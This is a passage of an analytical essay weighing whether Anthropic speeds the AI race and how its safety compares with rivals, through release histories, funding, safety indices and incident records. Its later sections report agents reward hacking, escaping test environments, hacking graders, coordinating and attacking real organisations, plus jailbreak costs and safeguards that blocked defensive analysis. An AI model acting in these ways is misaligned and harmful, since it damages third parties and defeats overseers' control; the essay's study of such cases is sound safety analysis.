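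Amodei's circle argued for scaling quickly because others would do it anyway, because a lab that was ahead could take time to make its models safe before releasing them, and because scaling early would avoid a more sudden jump later, when chips were cheaper. The second reason failed within weeks of the GPT-3 paper's publication, when OpenAI began offering the model to outside developers. A team can use a lead to take more time only if it controls what its company releases, and Amodei's team did not have that control.

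The precedent shows that a lab can speed up the field even when its founders worry about safety. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic as a company, which started after GPT-3, when the value of scaling was already publicly known.

### Release dates: ChatGPT and the Claude that Anthropic held back

A company that expects a rival to release a product soon has a reason to release its own earlier, because the first popular product gets the users and the attention. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) describes the best-documented case. Four people familiar with the matter said that when OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Altman immediately told staff to speed up a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on 30 November.

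OpenAI already had most of what it needed for ChatGPT. The full story, carried by Inside Retail, describes a "super-assistant" project and a separate chat interface that co-founder John Schulman was working on. At one point, OpenAI officials considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. If they would otherwise have kept to that date, the rumour about Claude brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months.

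Earlier accounts mention other pressures. Willison's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* summarises a report from early 2023 that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by "other companies", without singling out Anthropic. According to a Forbes article quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI nearly did not release the chatbot because its own staff were unimpressed. Forbes wrote that OpenAI had shelved it in favour of more specialised tools, but changed course in November after those tools failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion set off a wave of interest in AI.

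In techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), members of the ChatGPT team also recall a debate about timing, in which some colleagues wanted to wait for something more developed, and say that the failure of Meta's Galactica worried them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Galactica, an AI tool, produced inaccurate and biased summaries of scientific research and that Meta withdrew it after three days.

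Reuters's sources spoke more than three years after the event, during a bitter feud between the two companies. But a similar story had already appeared in forum comments on Anthropic's 2023 essay, where one writer gave about a 30% chance that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because somebody there saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The Reuters account makes it considerably more likely that knowledge of Claude affected when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but not that it prompted the product itself, which OpenAI was already developing.

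Anthropic describes the same year as one of restraint. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, writes that the company had about fifty people when it finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, and that Amodei held the model back because he did not want to start a race. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes his estimate that "probably the world gained a few months" from it. The delay hurt Anthropic's business, since OpenAI took the lead in the consumer market. Claude came out only in March 2023, according to NDTV.

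The two accounts are compatible because they use different baselines. If Anthropic had released Claude in August 2022 and it had become as popular as ChatGPT, the boom would have started about three months earlier. If Anthropic had not existed, the boom might have started three and a half months later than it did. Anthropic therefore deserves credit for holding Claude back, but its existence may still have sped up the boom. Holding a model back slows a race less if rivals know the model exists. Amodei told Perrigo that the decision to hold Claude back was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

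OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so releasing ChatGPT earlier did not bring GPT-4 forward by the same amount. The release mainly changed how much attention and money AI received. Amodei told Ezra Klein that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all trained better and better models in 2021 and 2022 while the public took surprisingly little notice. After ChatGPT, investors valued OpenAI at $29 billion, Fortune reported, and Google launched its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. An article carried by the AI Now Institute says ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". If the boom had begun a few months later, spending on chips and research would probably have risen later too, but it might have caught up quickly.

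### The dispute over pushing the frontier

A lab that always stays slightly behind its rivals gives them less reason to hurry. Some of Anthropic's early supporters thought this was its policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor, believed the company had committed not to advance the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen discussed the matter with Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only "second-best" ones until somebody else moved first. One critic reports that Nishad Singh, an executive at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that also invested, had the same impression.

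Anthropic employees have since told critics that this was a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment. The company's public wording was looser than the investors remember. In its 2023 essay, the company said only that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". In the forum comments on that essay, one writer recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front of the pack but not lead it.

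Amodei may have described an intention that his listeners took for a promise. He may have made a commitment and changed his mind as competition grew, or he may have let investors believe in a commitment he did not mean to keep. Without a written record of those conversations, outsiders cannot tell which. Several people independently came away with the same belief, which makes a misunderstanding by one listener less likely but does not rule out unclear wording.

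Any such policy ended in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Perrigo calls Claude 3 "by some measures" the most capable public system at the time, ahead of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks later. Anthropic responded on 20 June with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which TIME called the company's "latest broadside" in the race.

OpenAI must have started GPT-4o before it saw Claude 3, because the ten weeks between the two releases were too short to plan, train and test a new frontier model. Competition could still have affected when OpenAI released the model, what it charged and how long it spent on final tests. Claude 3 is therefore good evidence that Anthropic had stopped holding back, but not that OpenAI's research sped up as a result.

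Release pressure also affects the careful lab. In February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone make biological weapons without the right safeguards in place. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the model was days from release and Amodei was already under growing pressure.

### Copied ideas and coding agents

Rivals can save months of trial and error by copying a design that another lab has shown to work. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside data and software. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google DeepMind announced support in April. Both companies named the protocol, which is direct evidence that they copied it. OpenAI had offered its own ways of connecting models to tools since 2023, so the industry would probably have settled on another standard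 without Anthropic's. The protocol therefore saved rivals the time it would have taken to agree on one.

Coding agents are a more important case and a harder one to interpret. They edit files, run programs and correct their own mistakes instead of just suggesting the next line of code.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Cognition, a start-up, presents Devin, an agent for software engineering |
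| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic releases a preview of Claude Code, which works in a programmer's command line |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases Codex CLI, a similar command-line tool |
| 16 May 2025 | OpenAI releases a preview of a Codex agent that works in the cloud |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic makes Claude Code generally available |
| 25 June 2025 | Google releases Gemini CLI |
| Late 2025 | Anthropic releases a powerful update to Claude Code |
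| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex the same day |

Anthropic released Claude Code seven weeks before OpenAI's command-line tool and four months before Google's. A small team can build the software around the model in that time, so both companies could have copied the format. The models themselves took much longer to develop. Cognition had demonstrated the general idea a year before Claude Code, and OpenAI had sold models for writing code since 2021.

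The response to the late 2025 update is better documented. The Reuters story in Inside Retail reports that OpenAI, which earned much of its money from consumers, redoubled its work on business software and moved more resources into Codex. This shows that Anthropic's success changed what OpenAI worked on, but not that OpenAI's total progress sped up, because the people and chips came from other projects. However, coding agents also help researchers build AI, so moving effort into them could speed up the field even if total effort stayed the same.

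Anthropic has also followed OpenAI. According to the same story, Amodei saw OpenAI's early success with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and redirected researchers towards them around late 2024. Counting only the times Anthropic moved first would exaggerate its influence.

### Capital

A lab's fundraising can bring new money into AI and lead rivals to raise more. The largest early sum that was probably new money was FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic, which Perrigo reports. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, identified with effective altruism, a movement that took AI risk seriously early on. By September 2023, Anthropic's investors also included Google, Salesforce and Amazon, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), but it is less clear that their money was new to AI.

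Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, has argued that his investment made little difference because well-known AI founders can easily find money elsewhere. He may be right that Anthropic would have raised as much without him, but the field as a whole might still have raised less if Anthropic had not existed.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to go public in 2026 are the best-documented case of one lab's fundraising affecting another's. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially with regulators, and OpenAI followed a week later. Three people told Reuters that Altman clashed with his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could be ready so quickly. But OpenAI had already told some investors that it might go public in September, and a company needs months to prepare such a filing. Anthropic could have affected when OpenAI filed, but it is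 unlikely to have affected the decision to go public.

Later that year, OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Friar said the round was unplanned and that a news report had sparked it (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO*). She had an obvious reason to play down a rival's influence, but her explanation also shows that the dates alone can be misleading.

### Researchers and chips

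A safety-motivated lab can recruit people who would refuse to work for an ordinary AI company. These recruits learn to train frontier models and can later take that skill elsewhere. Amodei left OpenAI with six senior colleagues, and seven more OpenAI staff soon followed. By 2024, Anthropic had about 500 employees. The non-profit career adviser 80,000 Hours has recommended jobs there to people worried about AI risk, although a defender says it lists only roles with some connection to safety.

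Anthropic's founding mostly moved people who were already doing frontier work. Its later hires are more likely to have added people to the field, but some would have gone to other start-ups. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in January 2023 that researchers were already leaving the large technology companies for OpenAI and other smaller firms. Researchers also carry knowledge between labs when they change jobs. John Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in August 2024 and to Thinking Machines the next year. The career histories of Anthropic's researchers would be better evidence of this effect than any single move, because they could show how many came from outside AI and how many later joined rivals.

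A lab's chip orders leave fewer chips for others at first but encourage manufacturers to expand production later. They can also help improve the chips, as with Amazon's Trainium. Amazon was developing Trainium before it invested in Anthropic, but Anthropic became the chips' most important outside user and worked with Amazon's engineers on later versions. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to use Trainium too, which gave a rival access to hardware that Anthropic had helped improve. Without Anthropic, Amazon might have found another large customer to test the chips, though few companies had enough work for them.

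### Models that help build models

Four years earlier, AI models could hardly produce one coherent line of code, Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and they now write most of the code at the big AI developers.

A lab with a better model can do its own research faster, and so can any rival with access to it. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He said this was happening across the industry, including at Anthropic.

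A lab's model can help a competitor directly. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code in breach of Anthropic's terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is normal in the industry. If its engineers used Claude only for comparisons, OpenAI gained little. If they used it for everyday programming, OpenAI gained some speed, but only to the extent that Claude was better than its own coding models. xAI's use of Claude's output to train its own coding models is a clearer case, because the output went into the rival's product.

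Anthropic has tried to limit its own use of this channel. Parekh (2026) points out in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, although Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The wait does not slow a rival that uses the same model once it is on sale.

### Why these histories seldom identify a cause

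In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) attributes a race towards ever more powerful models to the split between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever either company releases something, people bet that the other will soon follow.

With frequent releases, though, some will follow each other closely by chance. Suppose OpenAI makes a notable release every three weeks on average, at random times. The chance that at least one falls in the two weeks after a given Anthropic release is

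1 − e^(−14/21) ≈ 49%

even if OpenAI ignores Anthropic completely. To find a reaction, an analyst would have to show that OpenAI releases more in those two weeks than at other times.

Labs also reach the same ideas at about the same time, because they read the same research, buy similar chips and hire from the same group of people. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, followed by Google in December, DeepSeek in January 2025 and Anthropic in February. Some of the later labs learned from OpenAI's success, but four companies could hardly have produced such models within six months unless they had already been working on related methods. Removing any one company might have changed the order of these releases more than their pace.

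The small gaps between labs make it even harder to detect one lab's effect. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). An effect of a few weeks would be indistinguishable from ordinary delays.

### Evidence that would do better

Internal documents written at the time would help most, and lawsuits are one way to get them. Musk's case produced the 2015 email, where OpenAI's founding argument is plainer than in any later recollection. For ChatGPT, the most useful would be a launch plan from before mid-November 2022 and Altman's messages from the following two weeks. If the plan set a March date and Altman cited Anthropic as the reason for changing it, that would nearly settle why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did. These documents still call for some caution,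 because executives may mention a competitor to motivate staff or win a larger budget for something they had already decided to do.

The gap between the releases of Claude 3 and GPT-4o was too short for GPT-4o to have been a reaction to Claude 3. Records of when companies started training their models would rule out many other supposed reactions to rivals' releases.

For investment rounds, the date talks began matters more than the date of the announcement. Investors' records could show whether a fund increased its total spending on AI after Anthropic's success or moved money from one lab to another. They could also show whether a rival's backers had first tried to invest in Anthropic.

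Events with causes outside the AI race are especially useful evidence. FTX collapsed in November 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI, and Anthropic lost a rich backer for its future rounds. By early February 2023, Google had invested about $300 million in Anthropic. This suggests Anthropic could quickly replace one source of capital. But it had already received $500 million from FTX, so the collapse did not test whether Anthropic could have got that far without FTX's money.

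Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model from November 2026 to January is another test, because rivals could slow down, carry on as planned or try to take advantage of the delay. Comparing their training schedules from before and after the announcement could show which they chose, but release dates alone probably won't, because a six-week change is too small to stand out.

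## Safety ratings and incidents compared across labs

Whether a safety-motivated lab is safer than its replacement depends on which company would take its place. That could be a leading rival such as OpenAI or Google, a company just behind the leaders such as xAI or Meta, or a Chinese developer if the American labs all stopped.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, scored nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3 (A+). Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (C+).

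| Possible replacement | Score | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.38 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | 1.78 |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | 2.19 |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| Simple average of the eight | 1.10 | 1.56 |

Anthropic's lead over xAI is about five times its lead over OpenAI. A simple average of rivals' scores is misleading because it gives Mistral as much weight as OpenAI, although Mistral is much less likely to build the decisive system. If we weight the scores by hypothetical chances of building that system, with 45% each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 5% each for Meta and xAI, the rivals' average is 2.03 and Anthropic's lead is only 0.63.

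Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run a copy and the developer cannot withdraw it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* covers these risks. None of the three Chinese companies in the index has published a safety framework, and only Z.ai answered the institute's survey, so their low scores partly reflect how little they disclose. They are also some months behind the leaders, so if one of them replaced an American lab, dangerous AI would probably arrive later. The accounting identity counts that delay under m, not in the safety margin.

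### How the index works

The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents. It also surveyed the nine companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six areas, so existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling far more capable AI, counts no more than information sharing.

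Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from the areas furthest from catastrophic risk. Both companies got a D+ for existential safety and a C+ for risk assessment, though OpenAI was slightly ahead on risk assessment. Going by the letter grades, about 60% of Anthropic's lead comes from governance and information sharing, and the rest from its grades for its safety framework and current harms. Good governance could matter a great deal in a crisis if it lets employees report a danger or directors stop a release. But one reviewer complained that companies promote their products as safer than others when they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

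Companies decide what to disclose, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety. It could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, and it had to assume their official reports were true. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not answer, although the reviewers also criticised it for the reported use of Grok to make sexual images of minors. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

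The top three labs have kept the same ranking, but the gaps between them have changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for safety frameworks and a D for existential safety. Six months later, Anthropic's framework got a B−, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C. One new reviewer had joined the panel, which alone could explain changes of this size.

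### Models that took the same tests

Tests of the models themselves depend less on what companies choose to publish. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public set of 17 such tests in December 2026. One measures reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

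OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and models with public weights from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. Google's rates ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* to 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Anthropic's margin over Google on this test depends mostly on which Google model is compared.

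*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) presents the argument for taking such cheating seriously, even though deleting a file is much less serious than a catastrophe. The argument has some experimental support from a study Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

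The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite order when it tested for cheating in cybersecurity exercises. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the exercise or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The Decoder reports that, in 475 runs per model, three OpenAI models cheated 11.4% to 14.1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%. If the runs were independent, chance alone would rarely produce the difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%), but it could easily produce the difference between Opus 4.7 and the OpenAI model with the lowest rate.

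A few weeks later, AISI reported an incident that reversed the order again. In ten of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, which it had given to several models, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet without permission. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, reports that 17 of the 19 such actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also done better when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025. According to VentureBeat, its o3 was better aligned than Claude.

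Tests of protection against misuse separate the labs more clearly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, compares four models under the same attacks. FAR.AI looked for a universal jailbreak, a reusable trick that gets a model to comply with more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, and an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every field cost $58. FAR.AI held some attacks back and calls its result a floor, not a certificate of safety.

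On this evidence, Anthropic is well ahead of xAI and Google on safety but has no measured lead over OpenAI. However, an attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough, so the risk of misuse depends mostly on that model's safeguards. A careful lab would remove the attacker's easiest option if it replaced xAI, but not if it joined a market that still included Grok.

The choice of test can affect measured safety more than the choice of lab. Cisco, which sells security products, attacked 15 models with single messages and then with longer conversations. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, so the two models had similar rates on the short test, but GPT-5.4's was about twice as high on the long one. Turning on reasoning mode in one version of Grok lowered the success rate of long attacks by 45 percentage points.

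### The break-ins of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The agents had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that the agents had communicated and worked together before the attack. According to Amodei, they also attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them.

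The response also showed that refusing dangerous requests can hinder defensive work. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that Hugging Face could not analyse the attack properly with American models because their safeguards interfered, so it used a model from Z.ai. A safety test that only rewards refusals would not detect this problem.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, which it found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It later found a fourth. In all four, Claude was attempting a hacking exercise that an outside company had built. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

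| Model | What it did | How it understood its situation |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Knew the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had a similar name to the fictional target |
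| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised it was not |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used a stolen login to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not |

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September it withdrew that account and called the behaviour misaligned. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

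Amodei writes that similar incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, but calls them less severe than OpenAI's. He has an interest in that judgement, but the incidents did differ, as Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence in its own incidents. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, nevertheless puts the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents at the same level on its scale for loss of control.

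Amodei also argues against dismissing the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure. This is sensible advice for preventing the next attack, but it weakens the replacement argument for his own company. If the same thing could have happened at any frontier lab, the safety margin between labs is small.

### Why the number of incidents is a poor measure

The number of incidents a lab publishes equals the number that happened, multiplied by the share it found and the share of those it disclosed. Suppose one lab has four incidents, finds them all and publishes them all. Another has twenty, finds only two because it searches so little, and publishes one. The second lab looks safer because it published a quarter as many incidents as the first, even though it had five times as many.

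The number of incidents a lab finds depends partly on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but nobody noticed it until August, when staff were collecting records for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate. The first search had missed those records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious. A lab that has never searched on this scale cannot know that it has had fewer incidents. In OpenAI's case, the victim detected the attack before OpenAI announced its part in it.

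Labs also differ in how many chances their models have to do harm. Anthropic's first three incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. But in most of those runs the model may never have had a working connection, so the rate among connected runs could be much higher. Comparing labs would require the same figure from each, for similar tests with similar safeguards. Outside testing also covers labs unevenly. All five models in AISI's cheating test came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the test could not have detected cheating by xAI's models.

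Publishing incidents is some evidence of care, because a reckless lab would be more likely to hide them. It can also be good publicity. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, an analyst jokingly paraphrases the disclosure as a boast about having more break-ins than OpenAI. The article also quotes Anthropic's warning that its three cases were not a controlled comparison.

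A fairer comparison would put every lab's models through the same faulty exercise. Anthropic has built a simulated version and published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to use. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This gap between Anthropic's own models is far larger than any gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in the shared tests of cheating, so a comparison of one pair of models may be out of date within months.

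### From present scores to future risk

The net-risk test uses the safety margin, r_C − r_L, but nobody knows how to convert a grade or a cheating rate into that number. An invented conversion shows how much the result depends on the choice of replacement. Suppose each point on the index lowers the risk from a lab's system by 2.3 percentage points, so that going from 0 to 4.3 would cut it from 20% to about 10%. In the worked example for the accounting identity, the lab needed a margin of 3.2 percentage points to break even.

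| Replacement | Lead on the index | Implied safety margin | Result if 3.2 points are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 0.9 points | Fails |
| Average rival, weighted by its chance of building the system | 0.63 | 1.4 points | Fails |
| Average rival, unweighted | 1.56 | 3.6 points | Passes |
| xAI | 2.01 | 4.6 points | Passes |

A lead in safety ratings could reduce risk by much more than assumed here. If catastrophe depends on one decision that a well-governed company gets right and others get wrong, a small lead in governance might lower the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points. The reduction could also be close to zero if the practices in the index have little effect on a superintelligent system.

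It is difficult to predict how even present models will behave outside a test. Anthropic writes that its checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as it found in these incidents, because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. In its later simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Their 30% rate may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet. It is even harder to predict the behaviour of a future model, which a lab may train with different methods and largely with the help of other AI.

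A lab's conduct may also change under pressure. How much safer it is than its rivals matters most when it has a dangerous system, a competitor close behind and investors waiting. Pledges to pause unilaterally would be the most relevant evidence of how a lab would act then, but according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped theirs.

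The most direct outside study of catastrophic risk inside the labs is a pilot that METR ran in early 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). This conclusion covers the companies jointly and does not rank them, so the difference in safety between them could be small or large.

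### If no lab can align such a system

Some critics, including the Future of Life Institute, which ranks Anthropic first, think the margin is near zero because nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), its chair, Max Tegmark, calls Anthropic the "most guilty" of the AI companies in the pursuit of AI that builds better AI. The institute expects this pursuit to produce systems that people cannot control. Its ranking and its criticism are consistent, because a company can have better practices than its rivals, which lowers r_L a little, and still do more to bring an uncontrollable system closer, which raises m.

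How much the objection matters depends on how likely it is to be right. Let u be the chance that no lab could make the decisive system safe in the time available, and d the safety margin if the problem is solvable. In the unsolvable case, both labs' systems fail and the margin is zero, so the overall margin is

(1 − u)·d

If d is four percentage points, as in the worked example, a u of 20% lowers the margin to 3.2 points, which is exactly break-even if the other terms stay the same. A u of 50% lowers it to two points, and the lab clearly fails the test. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, has estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. His figure is not an estimate of u, because it includes disasters that a more careful developer could have prevented and leaves out any that happen after that decade.

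Defenders can reply that a careful lab is more likely to notice that its system is unsafe and refuse to build or release it. But stopping reduces total risk only if the lab's evidence or example persuades its rivals to stop too, because the catastrophe still happens if one of them goes ahead.

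## Simulations of how much one lab changes the pace of AI

Release dates and news reports can't reveal an effect of a few weeks, so m, the number of months by which a lab's presence brings dangerous AI forward, has to be estimated by calculation. An analyst can estimate how much of the field's research the lab supplies and how much slower the rest would go without it, or simulate AI progress, change what a lab does, and see how far the dates move.

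### Counting research input

Let s be the lab's share of the research input behind AI progress, such as computing power or skilled staff. If others would replace a fraction ρ of it (the replacement share from market theory), the field loses s(1 − ρ) of its input when the lab is absent. It then runs at this fraction of its actual speed:

(1 − s(1 − ρ))^λ

The exponent λ reflects duplicated effort and is separate from the copying rate in the oil comparison. If λ is 1, a tenth less input makes the field a tenth slower. But when two labs run the same experiment, losing one of them doesn't slow the field, so λ is normally below 1. Economists call this duplication the stepping-on-toes effect.

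Suppose a lab supplies a quarter of the input for 60 months and λ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.6, the field without the lab has 10% less input and runs at the square root of 0.9, or 94.9% of its actual speed. The same progress takes 63.2 months instead of 60, so m is 3.2 months. If ρ is 0.8, m is 1.6 months. Other values of λ give:

| Replacement share | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 months | 9.3 months | 14.4 months |
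| 0.6 | 1.9 months | 3.2 months | 4.9 months |
| 0.8 | 0.9 months | 1.6 months | 2.4 months |

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat diminishing returns to parallel labour as a separate input to their model of AI improving its own software. A rough value for λ can also be derived from a proposal to slow AI down. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of AI companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. The company in their illustration uses 64% of its computing power for this research, so the limit would cut that share by about three-quarters. If the explosion were otherwise a year away, a year's delay would mean progress at half speed, which implies a λ of about 0.5.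 If it were six months away, λ would be about 0.75. This calculation leaves out the feedback from AI to research, and the 64% is an example rather than a measurement, but 0.5 looks like a reasonable choice.

A quarter is probably too high for Anthropic's average share since its founding. Epoch AI's figures for computing power and cloud spending in 2025 suggest that Anthropic had about 5% of the world's AI computing power, which was about an eighth of the total for the five leading American labs. With s at an eighth, ρ at 0.6 and λ at 0.5, m falls from 3.2 months to 1.6. Anthropic's share has grown quickly in 2026, but it was close to zero in 2021.

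Computing power is an imperfect measure of research because labs also use chips to serve customers. If two labs have the same number of chips, but one uses 64% of them for capabilities research and the other uses 32%, the first does two-thirds of their combined research. Staff counts are also imperfect, because a few dozen people can matter more than the next thousand. Leaving out China makes little difference to a lab's share. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that American computing power is about nine times China's, so a lab with 25% of the American total would have about 22.5% of the two countries' total.

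A bigger problem is that the gap in the formula widens at the same rate for five years. In the forecasting model from ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026), computing power grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, a field with 10% less input reaches each level of input about five weeks later than the real field. If the state of AI depends on all the research done so far, the field without the lab stays about five weeks behind and never falls 3.2 months behind. λ doesn't change this lag, because duplicated effort weakens the missing input and the yearly growth equally. The five-week figure fits a world where discoveries get harder as the field advances, since a lagging field still has the easier ones ahead of it.

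### How the AI Futures Project simulates progress

The best-known simulation is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. It follows a company's research progress through three stages.

The first stage ends when AI can do all of the company's coding. METR measures how long a programming task AI can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. The forecasters extend the trend in these measurements, then adjust it for slower growth in chips, money and staff, and for the help AI already gives researchers.

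In the second stage, AI improves at "research taste", the forecasters' term for choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes the human staff unnecessary.

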